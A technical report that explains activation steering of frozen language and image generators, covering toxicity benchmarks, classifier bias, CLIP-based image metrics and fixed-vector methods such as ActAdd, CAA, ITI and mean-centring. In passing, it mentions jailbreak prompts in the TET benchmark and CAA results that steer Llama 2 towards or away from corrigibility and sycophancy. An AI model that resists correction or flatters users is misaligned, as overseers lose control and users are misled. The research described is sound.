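# Steering frozen generative models: cheap interventions that reduce toxic text and add concepts to images

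## Frozen generative models and the places where they can be changed

Activation steering techniques change what a trained generative model produces without retraining it. A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of examples to produce text, images or other media. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a *frozen* model is one whose weights stay fixed after training. Steering changes the output by altering the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the model computes every time it runs. Finding a suitable change often takes no more than a few dozen example sentences and minutes of computing.

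Two tasks recur throughout this report. In the first, a person gives a language model the start of a heated exchange, and the model continues it with an insult. The aim is a continuation that stays fluent and on the subject but is not abusive. In the second, a person asks an image generator for a wolf and wants to add robots. That could mean a robot theme, with the whole picture turned to metal and circuitry, or an ordinary wolf with a robot standing beside it. Whether the added concept covers the whole picture or only one part of it matters a good deal for what steering can do.

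### How a language model produces a token

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The next token is usually drawn at random according to these probabilities, but it can also be the most probable one. The model appends the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes them in terms of the *residual stream*, and this is the most convenient picture for steering. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector travels up through the layers, and each layer adds two contributions to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*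 (2026) gives the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state of the stream at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention part draws on the states at that position and at earlier ones, which is how a reply can depend on a quarrel three sentences back. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. After the last layer the model rescales the state and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score (a *logit*) per vocabulary token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

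The parts of the network communicate only through this stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. If someone alters the stream at layer 10, every later layer computes from the altered numbers, and the change also affects later tokens that attend to that position. A small change in one place can therefore affect a whole paragraph. The drawback is that a change at layer 10 also shifts the inputs to any change planned for layer 11.

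A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer's output, and an activation is the number that unit produces for a particular input. Activations vary by prompt and token, while the weights stay the same. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has more than two billion weights. In this model, a normalisation layer, which rescales the stream to a standard range, outputs 2,304 activations per token.

### How a diffusion model produces an image

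Training an image generator of this kind starts by spoiling pictures. In the notation of *FlashControl* (2026), the training procedure mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the noise, or a closely related quantity, from the mixture. The timestep $t$ sets how much of the picture survives. To generate, the model runs the other way: it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a plain account of diffusion, adds how the text comes in: the network receives the caption at every denoising step.

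A text-to-image system therefore has at least two trained parts. A *text encoder* turns the prompt "a wolf in the snow" into vectors, and a *denoising network* uses them to clean up the noise. *EVLF* (2026) describes one common design, which works on a compressed version of the image and uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and expands it again, for denoising. Other systems use a transformer instead. Either way, the denoising network has layers and activations, as a language model does, but its activations sit on a grid, with a list of numbers for each position in the picture.

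Every denoising step is a full pass through the network, and ordinary generation needs many steps. To save time, developers *distil* the model by training a student network to match the slow teacher's images in one or a few passes. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) steered two four-step image generators, a distilled Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 Schnell. Later work from the same group at Apple moved to one-step generators. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) explains that activations follow a different distribution at each step, so a change fitted once suits a single pass but may not suit a long series of them. Much of the evidence on steered images thus comes from fast, distilled generators and may not apply to those that take many steps.

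Maiorca and colleagues also point out that the usual interventions apply the same change at every position of the grid. This is suitable for adding a robot theme but not for placing a robot to the left of the wolf, because the change contains no information about left and right.

### Four places to intervene

The most obvious way to steer a frozen model is to change its prompt. One can ask a language model to continue politely, or add "robot-themed" to an image caption, without any access to the model beyond the text box. Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a web page about the paper of the same name, says that the results are hard to predict, that users cannot ask for slightly more of a style, and that image generators often include things they were told to leave out. Apple is promoting an alternative to prompting, so this list is not neutral,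 but anyone who has used an image generator will recognise the complaints.

At the other end of the computation, the program can change the output probabilities before it picks a token, for example by lowering the probability of tokens that lead towards an insult. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) names several systems that do this, including GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE, which use additional models or predictors to estimate where the text is heading. A diffusion model has no token probabilities, and its nearest equivalent is *guidance*, a setting that exaggerates the effect of the prompt on each denoising step.

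One can also leave the original weights alone and train a small number of new ones beside them. These new weights are called an *adapter*, and the best-known kind is LoRA. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) trains LoRA adapters on example sentences for each concept the model is meant to talk about.

The remaining place to intervene is the activations, between the input and the output. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), whose own method works on the output scores, defines activation steering as changing a frozen model's internal activations while it runs. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), uses a similar definition and excludes methods that shift logits or the vectors of the input tokens. It focuses on language models and separately covers the sizeable literature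 on steering vectors for image generators. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues believed their activation steering method was the first to work on both language models and image generators.

All four are alternatives to *full fine-tuning*, which continues training the whole model on new examples. Fine-tuning repeatedly computes a correction for every weight and keeps those corrections in memory along with the model, so larger models need more compute and memory. It can also change behavior unintentionally, because the weights that produce insults also help produce everything else. Apple gives both reasons for using other methods. However, the steering papers mostly leave full fine-tuning out of their experiments. They compare their methods with one another, with prompts and sometimes with small adapters.

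### The common recipe

Most activation steering follows the same procedure, whatever the model.

1. Collect a *source set* of examples that show the behaviour to leave, and a *target set* that shows the behaviour to reach.
2. Run both sets through the frozen model and record the activations at the chosen layers.
3. For each of those layers, compute a map $T$ that moves the source activations towards the target activations.
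4. While the model generates, pass the layer's output through $T$, at a chosen strength $\lambda$, before the next layer receives it.

For toxicity, the source set contains toxic sentences and the target set contains harmless ones. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 of each and adds a *control set* of examples on which the model should behave exactly as before. The target set can also serve as the control set if the target is as broad as "harmless text". A narrow target, such as a stock refusal phrase, needs a separate control set, because otherwise the model may start refusing everything.

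To add a robot theme, one could use ordinary captions as the source set and the same captions with robot wording added as the target set. To remove a concept, one would use captions that contain it as the source and captions that don't as the target. The two sets should differ as little as possible apart from the concept, because $T$ picks up every difference between them. If the toxic examples all came from football forums and the harmless ones from an encyclopaedia, the map would push the model away from football as well as toxicity.

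Recording a sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty values for each unit, and most methods reduce these to one, either by averaging them or by keeping the value at the last token. For images, the average is over the positions of the grid. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average when they train the part of their method that detects toxic content, because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic. A sentence may start harmlessly and become toxic only at the end. Averaging creates a mismatch, because the method learns from whole sentences but acts on single tokens.

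In symbols, a network is a chain of functions, each of which is a layer or a block of layers. For an input $x$ the output is

$$o = f_{L+1} \circ f_L \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1(x),$$

which one reads from right to left: $f_1$ acts first, $f_2$ acts on its result, and so on. Steering slots the maps in between,

$$o = f_{L+1} \circ T_L \circ f_L \circ \dots \circ T_2 \circ f_2 \circ T_1 \circ f_1(x).$$

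The functions $f$ stay frozen, and only the maps $T$ are new. $L$ is the number of places where someone intervenes, which may be far smaller than the number of layers in the model. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) sets out this notation, and several later papers share it.

The maps themselves are usually very simple. Many treat each unit separately and replace its activation $a$ by

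$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta,$$

an *affine map*, with one number $\omega$ to multiply by and one number $\beta$ to add. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues show that a good part of the earlier literature fits this form. With $\omega = 1$, the map adds a constant to each unit, and the constants of a whole layer together make up a *steering vector*. With $\beta = 0$ and $\omega$ below 1, it turns the unit down. The methods differ mainly in how they arrive at the two numbers.

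The strength $\lambda$ sets how far to go from the original activation towards the mapped one:

$$T(a, \lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a).$$

If a unit has activation 2 and the map sends it to 5, then $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 3.5 and $\lambda = 1$ applies the map in full. For a steering vector the formula reduces to $a + \lambda\beta$, the form used in older papers. In those papers $\lambda = 1$ has no special meaning, and researchers try values well above it until one works. A strength of 8 in one method may therefore change the model as much as a strength of 1 in another.

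### What "cheap" means, and what steering requires

For Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, an efficient method needs few labelled examples, little training and few stored parameters, and adds little or no delay when the model runs. The method should also preserve the model's other abilities, since a model could avoid toxic text by answering every prompt with random words.

The number of examples varies widely, but it is tiny compared with the data used to train a model. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use 32 sentences per set. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues use 700 per set to make a language model talk about a given concept, and 2,048 captions to learn an image style.

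Training time depends on the method. The simplest methods only run the examples through the model and do some arithmetic on the recorded numbers. They don't need *backpropagation*, the procedure that traces an error back through the network to find how each parameter contributed to it, which accounts for much of the computation in ordinary training. More elaborate methods do use backpropagation, but they adjust only the numbers in the maps. Maiorca and colleagues report that a new concept takes seconds to minutes. That is fast enough for a developer who wants to suppress insults once, but far too slow for a website whose visitors type in a new theme and expect a picture right away.

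Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues calculate the storage needed for affine maps on 52 normalisation layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each layer has 2,304 activations, and each activation needs two numbers, so the maps consist of just under 240,000 numbers and take up 0.91 megabytes.

An affine map need not slow the model down at all. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, steering multiplies each activation by $\tilde\omega = 1 + \lambda(\omega - 1)$ and adds $\lambda\beta$. If the layer before it computes $\gamma a + \delta$, the two operations merge into

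$$\tilde\omega\gamma\, a + (\tilde\omega\delta + \lambda\beta),$$

which has the same form as the original layer, so one can write the new numbers over the old ones and run the model as usual. Strictly speaking the weights are then no longer frozen, although no training has touched them, and the user gives up the ability to turn $\lambda$ up and down. There is a further catch. When they remove a concept, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues by default apply the map only to activations within the range they saw in the source set. A check of that kind does not merge into a linear layer, so it has to remain as a separate step. Even so, a multiplication and an addition per activation are a very small expense next to the large matrix products of the model itself.

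The loss of other abilities is the hardest side effect to measure. For text, researchers usually test how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text and how it scores on a test of general knowledge. For images, they usually check whether the wolf is still there.

To steer a model through its activations, a person must be able to run it with code that records and changes them, and must know which layers to use. The experiments therefore use models whose weights anyone can download, such as Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Stable Diffusion XL. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet can write prompts, and sometimes see or adjust output probabilities, but they cannot record or change the activations. The company that runs the model can, and its customers may have no way of knowing. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* is about steering that providers do not disclose.

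## How toxicity, added concepts and damage are measured

To test a steering method, researchers need prompts that normally bring out the unwanted behaviour, a way to recognise that behaviour in the output, and a check that the model still works. Testing every setting of every method produces too many outputs for people to read, so researchers mostly use other models to detect the behaviour, and those models' mistakes affect the results.

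### Prompts that bring out toxic text

Most toxicity experiments draw on one collection of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity detector. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxic sentences are fairly rare even on the internet, so the researchers sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. They cut every sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. Roughly 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic themselves. Models also complete some of the harmless-looking prompts with abuse.

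Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and checked whether at least one was toxic. With GPT-2 this happened for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The steering experiments at Apple use a milder measure, the *toxicity rate*: the model writes one continuation per prompt, and the researchers count the share that a classifier labels toxic. The two measures give very different numbers. If each continuation independently had a 4% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would be

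$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{25} \approx 0.64.$$

Toxicity rates also depend on the choice of prompts. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues pick 1,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, while *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,199 especially challenging ones from the same dataset. Toxicity rates on the two sets are therefore not comparable.

Because people rarely talk to a chatbot in half-sentences, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, started from more than a million real conversations with 25 language models. They kept the 6,571 opening prompts whose replies were classified as hateful by HateBERT, a classifier trained on messages from controversial Reddit communities. They ran these prompts through five open models, used Perspective to score the replies for six kinds of abuse, such as insults and threats, and took the thousand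 prompts with the highest-scoring replies for each kind. Removing overlaps left the 2,546 prompts of the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) set. Some are *jailbreaks*, prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safety training.

ChatGPT 3.5 got a toxicity score of 24.4 on TET, against 5.3 on similarly toxic prompts from ToxiGen, an older set of machine-written statements about minority groups. The TET score is higher partly because Luong and colleagues chose prompts that had already produced toxic replies.

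TET and RealToxicityPrompts can also rank models differently. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma 2 2B was more toxic than Qwen-1.5B, another small open model, on RealToxicityPrompts (4.0% against 3.0%) but much less toxic on TET (13.4% against 23.1%).

### The classifier and the judge

Perspective runs on a server that researchers don't control. *TriEval* (2026), which proposes a lightweight set of tests for language models, notes that the detector can change between versions, making old experiments hard to repeat. Both Apple papers instead use an open-source classifier that anyone can download and keep unchanged. It is based on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text rather than writing it.

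Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues also measure toxicity with Llama3-8B-instruct, a general chat model. They prompt it to answer "yes" if a sentence is toxic and "no" otherwise, and count the sentence as toxic if the logit for "yes" is higher than the logit for "no".

The classifier and the judge give very different toxicity rates. On the same outputs from unsteered Gemma 2 2B, the classifier flags 4.17% as toxic and the judge flags 13.42%. After one kind of steering, the rates fall to 0.56% and 4.14%, which is a 7.5-fold reduction by the classifier's measure but only a 3.2-fold reduction by the judge's.

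These figures don't show which of the two is closer to a human reader. Gehman and two of his co-authors compared their own judgements with Perspective's and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. Many of the disagreements may have been borderline cases. Still, an error rate of one text in five is high when only one text in 25 is supposed to be toxic.

The percentages are also based on few toxic texts. Out of 1,000 prompts, 4.17% is about 42 toxic texts before steering, and 0.56% is about 6 after. With three fewer toxic texts after steering, the reduction would have been 14-fold, and with three more it would have been less than 5-fold. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues ran the experiment five times, which reduces this uncertainty. Pooling the runs gives about 209 toxic texts before steering and 28 after. If the runs are independent, a rough 95% interval for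 the reduction is 5-fold to 11-fold.

That effect is clearly real, but the measure is unreliable for ranking methods with similar scores. The best result in the same comparison, 0.54%, beats 0.56% by only one text out of 5,000. TET is less affected by a difference of a few texts, because 13.4% of its 2,546 prompts is about 341 texts.

### Checking for damage

The most common test of utility is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

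$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 14 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely tokens.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues use perplexity in two ways. They measure the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, where a rise means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary prose. They also use a separate unsteered model, Mistral-7B, to measure the perplexity of the steered model's output, where a rise means that the text has become stranger.

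Low perplexity does not guarantee good text, because a model that repeats one phrase forever is very easy to predict. The researchers therefore also compute Self-BLEU, which measures how closely the outputs resemble one another and reaches 1 if they are all identical. Unsteered Gemma 2 2B scores 0.130, and three kinds of steering give scores between 0.134 and 0.144, so the outputs stay nearly as varied as before.

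Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare. For unsteered Gemma 2 2B on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, one Apple paper reports 13.98 and the other 14.79.

The other standard test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers law, medicine, mathematics and dozens of other subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The prompt gives five solved questions before each one the model has to answer.

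Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report a case in which the toxicity rate alone would be badly misleading. They tested CAA, which adds the mean difference between target and source activations as a fixed vector, both at the middle layer only and at every layer.

| Model and intervention | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 4.30% | 18.62% | 8.49 | 48.31% |
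| DeepSeek-7B, CAA at middle layer | 4.72% | 19.07% | 8.73 | 44.76% |
| DeepSeek-7B, CAA at every layer | 0.07% | 0.33% | over 1,000 | 23.14% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.03% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CAA at every layer | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.86% |

CAA at every layer almost eliminates toxic text from DeepSeek-7B, but it does so by destroying the model. The perplexity matches that of a model choosing at random among more than a thousand tokens, and the exam score is no better than guessing. The researchers call such results invalid. Gemma 2 2B also loses nearly all of its ability to answer exam questions, although its perplexity of 23.5 could suggest only moderate damage.

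They ran CAA only at its default strength, however, and a weaker setting might have worked better.

### Trade-off curves

A fairer comparison runs each method at many strengths and plots toxicity against perplexity. Each method's curve starts at the unsteered model, and as the strength rises, toxicity usually falls and perplexity usually grows. A method whose curve lies below another's removes more toxicity for the same damage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much damage the user will accept.

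Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues test a range of strengths in this way. For each method, they report only the lowest toxicity rate, as measured by the classifier, among the strengths that raise Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Some limit is necessary, but this one is a bit arbitrary. It allows a rise of 7% for Gemma 2 2B and 11% for Llama3-8B, whose perplexity starts at 9.06. It also covers only one kind of damage. The setting behind the 0.56% result raises Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81, within the limit, but raises the perplexity of the generated text by 1.31.

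The researchers also choose the strength using the same toxicity scores that they report, so a method tested at many strengths has more chances to get a low count by luck. With only six toxic texts per run, chance can noticeably affect the count. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring toxicity on another would avoid this selection effect.

### Whose text the classifiers misjudge

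Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that toxicity detectors exaggerate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences such as "I'm a gay man", partly because they rely too much on particular words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews much of the evidence for this. In a 2019 study, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. In a 2021 study, a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

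In one test, four hate-speech detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. But their accuracy was only about 18% to 40% on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group may use in solidarity.

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems had to separate hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, they did worse than individual native speakers.

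Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. That explanation is less plausible for his matched sentences. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scores 0.90.

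The errors also vary with the group a text is about. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports accuracies between 41% and 100% for different target groups. It also reports 20% higher accuracy on GPT-3's text than on human text, but Gehman and colleagues found better agreement on human text. The direction of this difference probably depends on what the model was asked to write.

Using a language model as judge may not solve the problem. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) treats the problem as open. Its data include the verdicts of 56 language models on 2,000 comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people. It defines a fair judge as one that flags both halves equally often, which is suitable only if both contain the same share of toxic comments.

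A steered model's toxicity rate can therefore fall for the wrong reason. The model might insult gay people less only because it mentions them less, or it might have lost some of its ability to read and write a dialect that classifiers tend to rate as toxic. Two 2021 papers, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al.) and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al.), found that models detoxified by earlier methods had become worse at predicting text about minorities and text in their dialects.

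The usual utility tests would probably miss this, since Wikipedia and MMLU contain very little dialect. It would be easy to also measure perplexity on dialect text. Ghimire tested a different classifier, so the bias of the RoBERTa classifier in the Apple experiments would have to be measured separately.

### Measuring a concept in an image

For images, most of the work falls to CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and pieces of text into vectors. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

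$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues use CLIP as a *zero-shot classifier*, one that needs no examples of the concept. They compare each image with a sentence that names the concept or style and with "A picture of something". If the first sentence fits better, they count the image as showing the concept. About 12% of unsteered images from Stable Diffusion XL already pass this test for the styles in their experiments, which is the baseline for judging steered models.

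*CLIPScore* is the similarity itself, without the yes-or-no decision. Maiorca and colleagues compute it twice for each image. The similarity to the original caption indicates whether the image still shows the wolf, and the similarity to the concept indicates whether it now shows the robot theme. Unsteered images from DMD2, a one-step image generator, score 0.467 against the caption and 0.204 against the concept. The scores vary within a narrow range, so they are hard to interpret. In the experiments of Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, two methods differed by 0.01 in CLIPScore against the style, but people preferred the higher-scoring method's images by more than two to one.

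Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also compare the steered image with the unsteered one. This is a stricter test of preservation than comparing the steered image with the caption, because a wolf in a new pose still fits the caption but looks less like the unsteered image. A perfect score is undesirable because it would mean that steering had changed nothing.

None of these scores directly measures where a concept appears in an image. A picture of a metal wolf and a picture of an ordinary wolf beside a robot might both match "robot" well, although a user who asked for one would not want the other. Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP scores often disagree with human perception, and they use them mainly to compare steering methods of the same form. Their method also computes its interventions from CLIP vectors, so CLIP scores are not an independent test of it.

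Researchers can instead ask people. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues had ten participants make 1,000 choices in total among images from three methods. They asked which image best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the unsteered image. Because the question combines three criteria, we can't tell from the answers which one determined each choice.

Maiorca and colleagues assess each criterion separately. In the first stage of their study, 19 people judged whether single images were faithful to the original prompt, ignoring the style. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, did the same on a larger scale. For DMD2 images with the concept written into the prompt, the model accepted 83.1% and the people 57.7%. For steered images, the figures were 70.1% and 43.7%. The model accepted far too many images compared with the people, but the gap between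 prompting and steering was similar, at 13 percentage points for the model and 14 for the people.

In the second stage, the judges saw two images side by side and chose the one that showed the concept better. Only images that had kept their original content under both methods reached this stage, so the comparison leaves out those that steering had spoiled. The human judges gave 285 answers, 150 of which were "both" or "none". Of the remaining 135, 95 favoured the steered image, which is 70% of the stated preferences but only a third of all answers.

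## Adding a fixed vector to the activations

The simplest way to steer a model is to add the same vector to a layer's activations, whatever the input:

$$a' = a + \lambda v.$$

Here $a$ stands for all the activations of a layer at one token position, and $v$ is the steering vector.

The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that a language model represents many recognisable concepts, such as hostility, as directions in the space of its activations. If so, moving an activation along a concept's direction gives the output more of that concept. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work on word vectors, whose sums and differences capture some relations of meaning, and on simple linear classifiers that can detect concepts from a model's activations.

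Steering with a fixed vector requires the same direction to work for every input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that almost any function looks linear over a short enough distance. If a vector works on familiar prompts, that may only show that the model is linear near those prompts.

### One pair of prompts

ActAdd (Activation Addition) gets its vector from just two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) choose a prompt $p_+$ (such as "Love") that expresses the property they want, and a prompt $p_-$ (such as "Hate") that expresses the opposite.

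1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both through the model and record the residual stream $h_\ell$ at the input to layer $\ell$.
3. Subtract at each token position $i$, which gives $v_i = h_\ell(p_+)_i - h_\ell(p_-)_i$.
4. Run the user's prompt up to layer $\ell$, add $\lambda v_i$ to its activations from the first token onwards, and let the model continue.

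This directly changes only as many positions as the two prompts have tokens, and affects the rest of the text through attention. With the "Love" and "Hate" pair, the steered model continues "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues reported in *Activation Addition*, the first version of the paper, that adding the positive prompt's activations without subtracting the negative prompt's works less well.

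To find the best layer, the researchers subtracted the activations of a blank space from those of "weddings" and tried the resulting vector at each of the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL. Layer 6 worked best, with more than 90% of the continuations mentioning weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. They say that middle layers generally work best, so their main example, which uses an early layer, is an exception.

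A single pair also leaves irrelevant differences in the vector, such as the spelling of "Love" and "Hate" and the words that usually follow them. Turner and colleagues tried different pairs until they found ones that worked, so we can't tell from their examples how often a first attempt succeeds.

### Averages over many pairs

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair in their method, CAA, consists of two copies of a multiple-choice question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters,

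$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(q_i, c_i^+) - a_\ell(q_i, c_i^-)\right],$$

where $q_i$ is a question and $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ are the two letters. The question is the same in both copies, so most of what it contributes cancels out. During generation, CAA adds $\lambda v$ at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

The researchers tried every layer with strengths of 1 and −1. Layer 13 worked best in the version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, and layer 14 or 15 in the version with 13 billion.

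One behaviour tested was corrigibility, here the willingness to accept changes to oneself. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, worked less well. It lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56 at −1, as intended, but also lowered it slightly, to 0.60, at 1.

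Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA does little harm to the model's general knowledge. They tested this with MMLU questions cut down to two options. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Most vectors changed this by a few hundredths, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57. Random guessing would give 0.5, so subtracting that vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

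A layer with only two units is enough to see what a mean difference does. Suppose that toxic sentences have average activations of $(3, 1)$ and non-toxic ones $(1, 2)$. The steering vector is then

$$v = (1, 2) - (3, 1) = (-2, 1),$$

and adding it once moves the toxic mean exactly onto the non-toxic mean.

### Directions from a classifier

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) acts inside the attention part of the model, which consists of many *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own output. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) aimed to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with true and false answers.

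For every head, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones,

$$p(\text{true}) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the head's output at the last token of the answer and sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Many classifiers did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on answers it had not seen in training. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For every token that the model generates, they change the output of those heads to

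$$z' = z + \alpha\sigma\theta.$$

The vector $\theta$, scaled to length one, is the classifier's *normal*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. Because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, the strength $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations.

The classifier's normal was a less effective steering direction than the difference between the two means. Li and colleagues scored LLaMA-7B by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, which keeps a model from scoring well by always declining to comment. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering along random directions gave 31.2%, along the classifier's normal 34.8%, and along the mean difference 42.3%. They therefore used the mean difference in their other experiments and kept the classifiers only for choosing heads.

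The two-unit example suggests why. If both sets of sentences vary a lot in the first unit and very little in the second, a classifier will rely mostly on the second, so its normal will point almost straight up. But most of the distance between the means is in the first unit, and moving straight up doesn't reduce that distance.

The choice of heads also mattered. Changing every head gave at most 35.4%, at a strength of 5. Changing only the selected heads worked best at a strength of 20, which moves their outputs by twenty standard deviations, far outside the normal range. The model presumably still works at that strength only because most of its heads are unchanged.

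### Subtracting the average of ordinary text

For some behaviours there is no obvious opposite. A developer may have a collection of fantasy stories, for example, but no idea what the opposite of a fantasy story would be. One could simply average the activations of the stories and use the result as the steering vector, but Jorgensen and colleagues explain why this works badly. They write each activation as

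$$x_i = s_i f + b + n_i,$$

where $f$ is the direction of the behaviour, $s_i$ says how strongly text $i$ shows it, $b$ is an offset that all texts share, and $n_i$ is everything peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts removes most of $n_i$ but leaves $b$, which is large. Their method, *mean-centring*, estimates $b$ from a sample of the model's training text and subtracts it:

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}}.$$

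They add the vector at a single layer, at the final token position.

In the two-unit example, the non-toxic mean by itself is $(1, 2)$. Adding it to a toxic activation of $(4, 1)$ gives $(5, 3)$, which is even further from the non-toxic mean. Now suppose that a quarter of ordinary text is toxic. Its mean is $(1.5, 1.75)$, and mean-centring gives

$$v = (1, 2) - (1.5, 1.75) = (-0.5, 0.25).$$

This vector points in the same direction as the mean difference but is a quarter as long, so it needs four times the strength for the same effect.

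To see what the vectors contained, Jorgensen and colleagues looked up the GPT-2 XL vocabulary tokens most similar to each one. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same five closest tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the closest tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy and "victorious" for sports. In another test, they used vectors to make GPT-J-6B perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At the best layer, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, but it did not help at every layer.

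| Method | Examples | Where it adds the vector | Tokens it changes directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | One pair of prompts | One layer | The first few in the prompt |
| CAA | Hundreds of question pairs | One layer | Every token after the prompt |
| ITI | Labelled true and false answers | 48 attention heads | Every generated token |
| Mean-centring | Target texts and a sample of ordinary text | One layer | The final token |

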